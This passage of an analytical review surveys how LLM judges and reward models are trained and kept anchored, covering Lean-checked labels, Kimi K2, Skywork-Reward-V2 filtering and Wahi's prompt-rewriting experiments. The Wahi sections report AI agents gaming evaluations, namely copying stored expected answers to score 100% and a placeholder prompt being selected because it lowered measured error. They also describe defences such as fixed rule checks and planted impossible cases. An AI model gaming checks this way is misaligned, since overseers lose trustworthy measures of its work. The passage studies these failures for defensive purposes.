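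*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trained its judge on about 2,000 expert labels and chose cases for the experts partly by how uncertain the judge was. Choosing cases by uncertainty is an efficient way to settle split verdicts but a poor way to find errors the judge is confident about.

A program can supply the labels if someone first translates the proof into a formal language. *LeanPRM* (2026) does this with Lean, which checks formal proofs mechanically. It labels every step before the first one that Lean rejects "correct" and all others "incorrect". The method produced 152,005 step labels for 10,634 proofs with no human annotation. With the same recipe and training budget, judges trained on these labels beat judges trained on existing human-labelled data on four of five benchmarks.

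Lean's labels can still be wrong, because a faulty translation can make a sound step fail. But the judge doesn't help produce them, so its mistakes can't become training labels.

### Anchoring open-ended verdicts in checkable tasks

Kimi K2, a 2025 language model from Moonshot AI, uses written criteria to compare pairs of its own answers to open-ended prompts. Moonshot first trained it as a judge on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the company kept updating the judge with the model's latest attempts at tasks whose results a program could check. This was meant to help the judge's standards keep pace with the model it was judging.

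This anchor stays in place throughout training, but it covers different questions from the ones the judge has to answer. K2 might learn from failed programs to test a claim before accepting it, but it would not learn from them how to wash wool, for example. Some transfer is plausible, since CoVerRL improved as a judge after training on mathematics. In its account of the K2 judge, Moonshot reports neither error rates nor a comparison run without the updates.

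Moonshot acknowledges that K2's judge may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous, because its criteria penalise disclaimers and reward clear, single answers. Checkable tasks are unlikely to correct this, since they usually have a definite answer and hedging seldom helps. *Step 3.5 Flash* handles the problem separately from the judge's preference by giving zero reward to answers with overconfident claims or fabricated citations. It also builds a length penalty into the judge's confidence score.

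The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how judges in K2's successor now also assess coding and search agents, supplementing checkable rewards. Moonshot uses several alternative sets of criteria so that the model cannot gain by exploiting just one. The description again gives no error rates for the judges.

Another option is to train a judge to match a stronger model's verdicts. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the judge earns a reward of 1 for matching a teacher model's score and 0 otherwise. The paper trains its own judge because ready-made ones often become unreliable as the answers they assess become less familiar. The teacher could have the same weakness.

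### Human labels and agreement filtering at scale

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skywork-Reward-V2* how they combined human labels with agreement filtering. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained reward models on the 26 million that passed their filters. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs.

The human work took place in the first eight rounds. A strict protocol required annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and to run the code for programming tasks. Language models labelled other pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. In each round, Liu and colleagues tested the reward model on the human labels and searched for new pairs resembling its mistakes. They retrieved up to eight new pairs for each pair it misjudged, and one for a pair it judged correctly with 90% confidence. Unlike a search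 based on uncertainty, this method can find errors the model makes confidently, provided the human-labelled set contains examples of them.

An agreement filter then processed millions of pairs without human review. It kept a pair if the existing label matched the verdict of a "gold" reward model, trained only on human-verified data, and the verdict of either the main reward model or the language-model judges. Liu and colleagues also tried reversing the labels of rejected pairs, and had people check samples of both the kept and the rejected pairs.

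| Reward models used for filtering | People agree with the kept label | People agree with the reversed label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two older models together | 71% | 60% |
| Main model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Main and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The better of the two older models scored 72% and 61% by itself, so requiring the second to agree added nothing. The gold model alone did nearly as well as the full filter, so most of the accuracy came from the human labels behind that model, and less came from agreement. People still disagreed with 14% of the kept labels. Liu and colleagues don't state the sample sizes, so the margin of error is unknown.

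The eight rounds were also run with only the main reward model and language models as filters. The average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 74.2 without human guidance and from 71.0 to 79.0 with it. Adding the reversed pairs raised the final scores to 74.5 and 83.0, respectively.

The automatic version improved unevenly and then levelled off, but it didn't collapse. The test favoured automatic filtering, because it used the same pools of pairs that the search based on human labels had collected. Liu and colleagues conclude that fully automatic curation was unsatisfactory, but note that they couldn't afford to try it at scale with the newest reasoning models.

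The value of a human label depended heavily on how people produced it. In a test of the first round, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Adding written criteria for each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, which included outside tools, raised it to 3.2. Quick human opinions may therefore do little to limit drift in a judge that already evaluates answers in detail.

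The finished reward models also have limits. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a later open recipe for training a language model, used one of them as its source of reward. On prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while separate tests showed the trained model getting worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. The developers could not have seen this decline from the reward alone. They concluded that the reward model couldn't score those prompts reliably and used a different set for the final run.

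### Six rounds of changes to a judge's prompt

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on months of running systems in which one language model rewrites another's prompt to get better scores. Nine of the ten evaluation suites cover legal and commercial documents. The tenth covers code quality and is the only one in which Wahi could compare a judge's numerical scores with reference scores over several rounds.

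The judge rated 54 code repositories on a five-point scale. Each round changed only the prompt, so the judge could not become more confident in its errors by training on them, and restoring an earlier prompt would undo any round.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original criteria | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
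| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in frontend code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the criteria achieved nothing and that only the change in output order helped. An effect of output order is plausible, because a judge that gives its score first can only justify it afterwards. But exact matches rose only from 25 repositories to 28, in single runs, so the improvement is quite uncertain.

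The reference scores are also less reliable than the term "expert scores" suggests, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39. A prompt tuned on the 15 matched 80% of the engineers' scores but only 51.9% of all 54, which implies that it matched about 41% of the model's scores. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, but errors in the model's scores could also account for some of it.

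### Why Wahi puts fixed rules beside the judge

Wahi's case for fixed rules rests mainly on incidents. In one, the rewriting model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring program could then not read the judge's output, so it gave every repository a default score of 3. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt.

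In another incident, a data error labelled a contract compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system treated the correct objection to the contract as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Elsewhere, agents with access to stored results copied the expected answers and scored 100% on a test suite, compared with 68.1% without that access. The copying was revealed when they passed a case that had no reasonable answer.

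Wahi now has a program check every proposed change before a language model reviews it. The program limits how much the prompt can change, looks for instructions to read files, and confirms that the output keeps its format. The program's rejection overrides the reviewing model's approval, but never the reverse. Wahi also plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Across about 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals. Six of these were changes that passed the program's checks and the model's review but then lowered measured performance, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Labelled test cases caught all six, so fixed rules also need sound labels. A program that checks format would have missed the error about tax clauses. The count also includes the placeholder incident, which Wahi elsewhere says only a human audit caught. The benefit of each rule remains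 unclear without a comparison between runs with and without the rules.

### Which anchors remain, and what goes unpublished

These systems differ most in what still holds the labels in place once the judge is doing most of the work.

| Judge | Anchor in the later stages | Published evidence about the judge or its labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shao and colleagues | No human annotation in the last two rounds | Quality check without figures; expert grades for final proofs |
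| Kimi K2 | Results of checkable tasks | No error rates in the account of the judge |
| Liu and colleagues | Reward model trained on human-verified pairs | Human agreement with filtered labels; benchmark scores for eight rounds |
| *LeanPRM* | Lean's verdict on each translated step | Results on five benchmarks |
| Wahi | Reference scores, mostly from a model, and fixed rules | Agreement and error for six rounds |

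*Reward Engine* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to judging AI agents that use tools. Its developers test the judge on counterexamples before use, accept a repair only if it passes all earlier tests, and then freeze the judge while it is in use. Freezing prevents drift during that period, but any error the tests missed remains.

Wahi and Liu et al. publish results for every round, but only as averages. DeepSeek and Moonshot could have privately compared early and late verdicts on the same labelled cases, but their descriptions of their judges do not include such a comparison.

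Reports of unsuccessful runs are even harder to find, because a company whose judge collapsed has little reason to publish one. Published successes therefore probably overstate how often these methods work. The failures that are reported, such as the degraded reasoning in *ProofVerifier* and the unreliable prompts in *Rufus-Air*, come from projects that found another way to finish.
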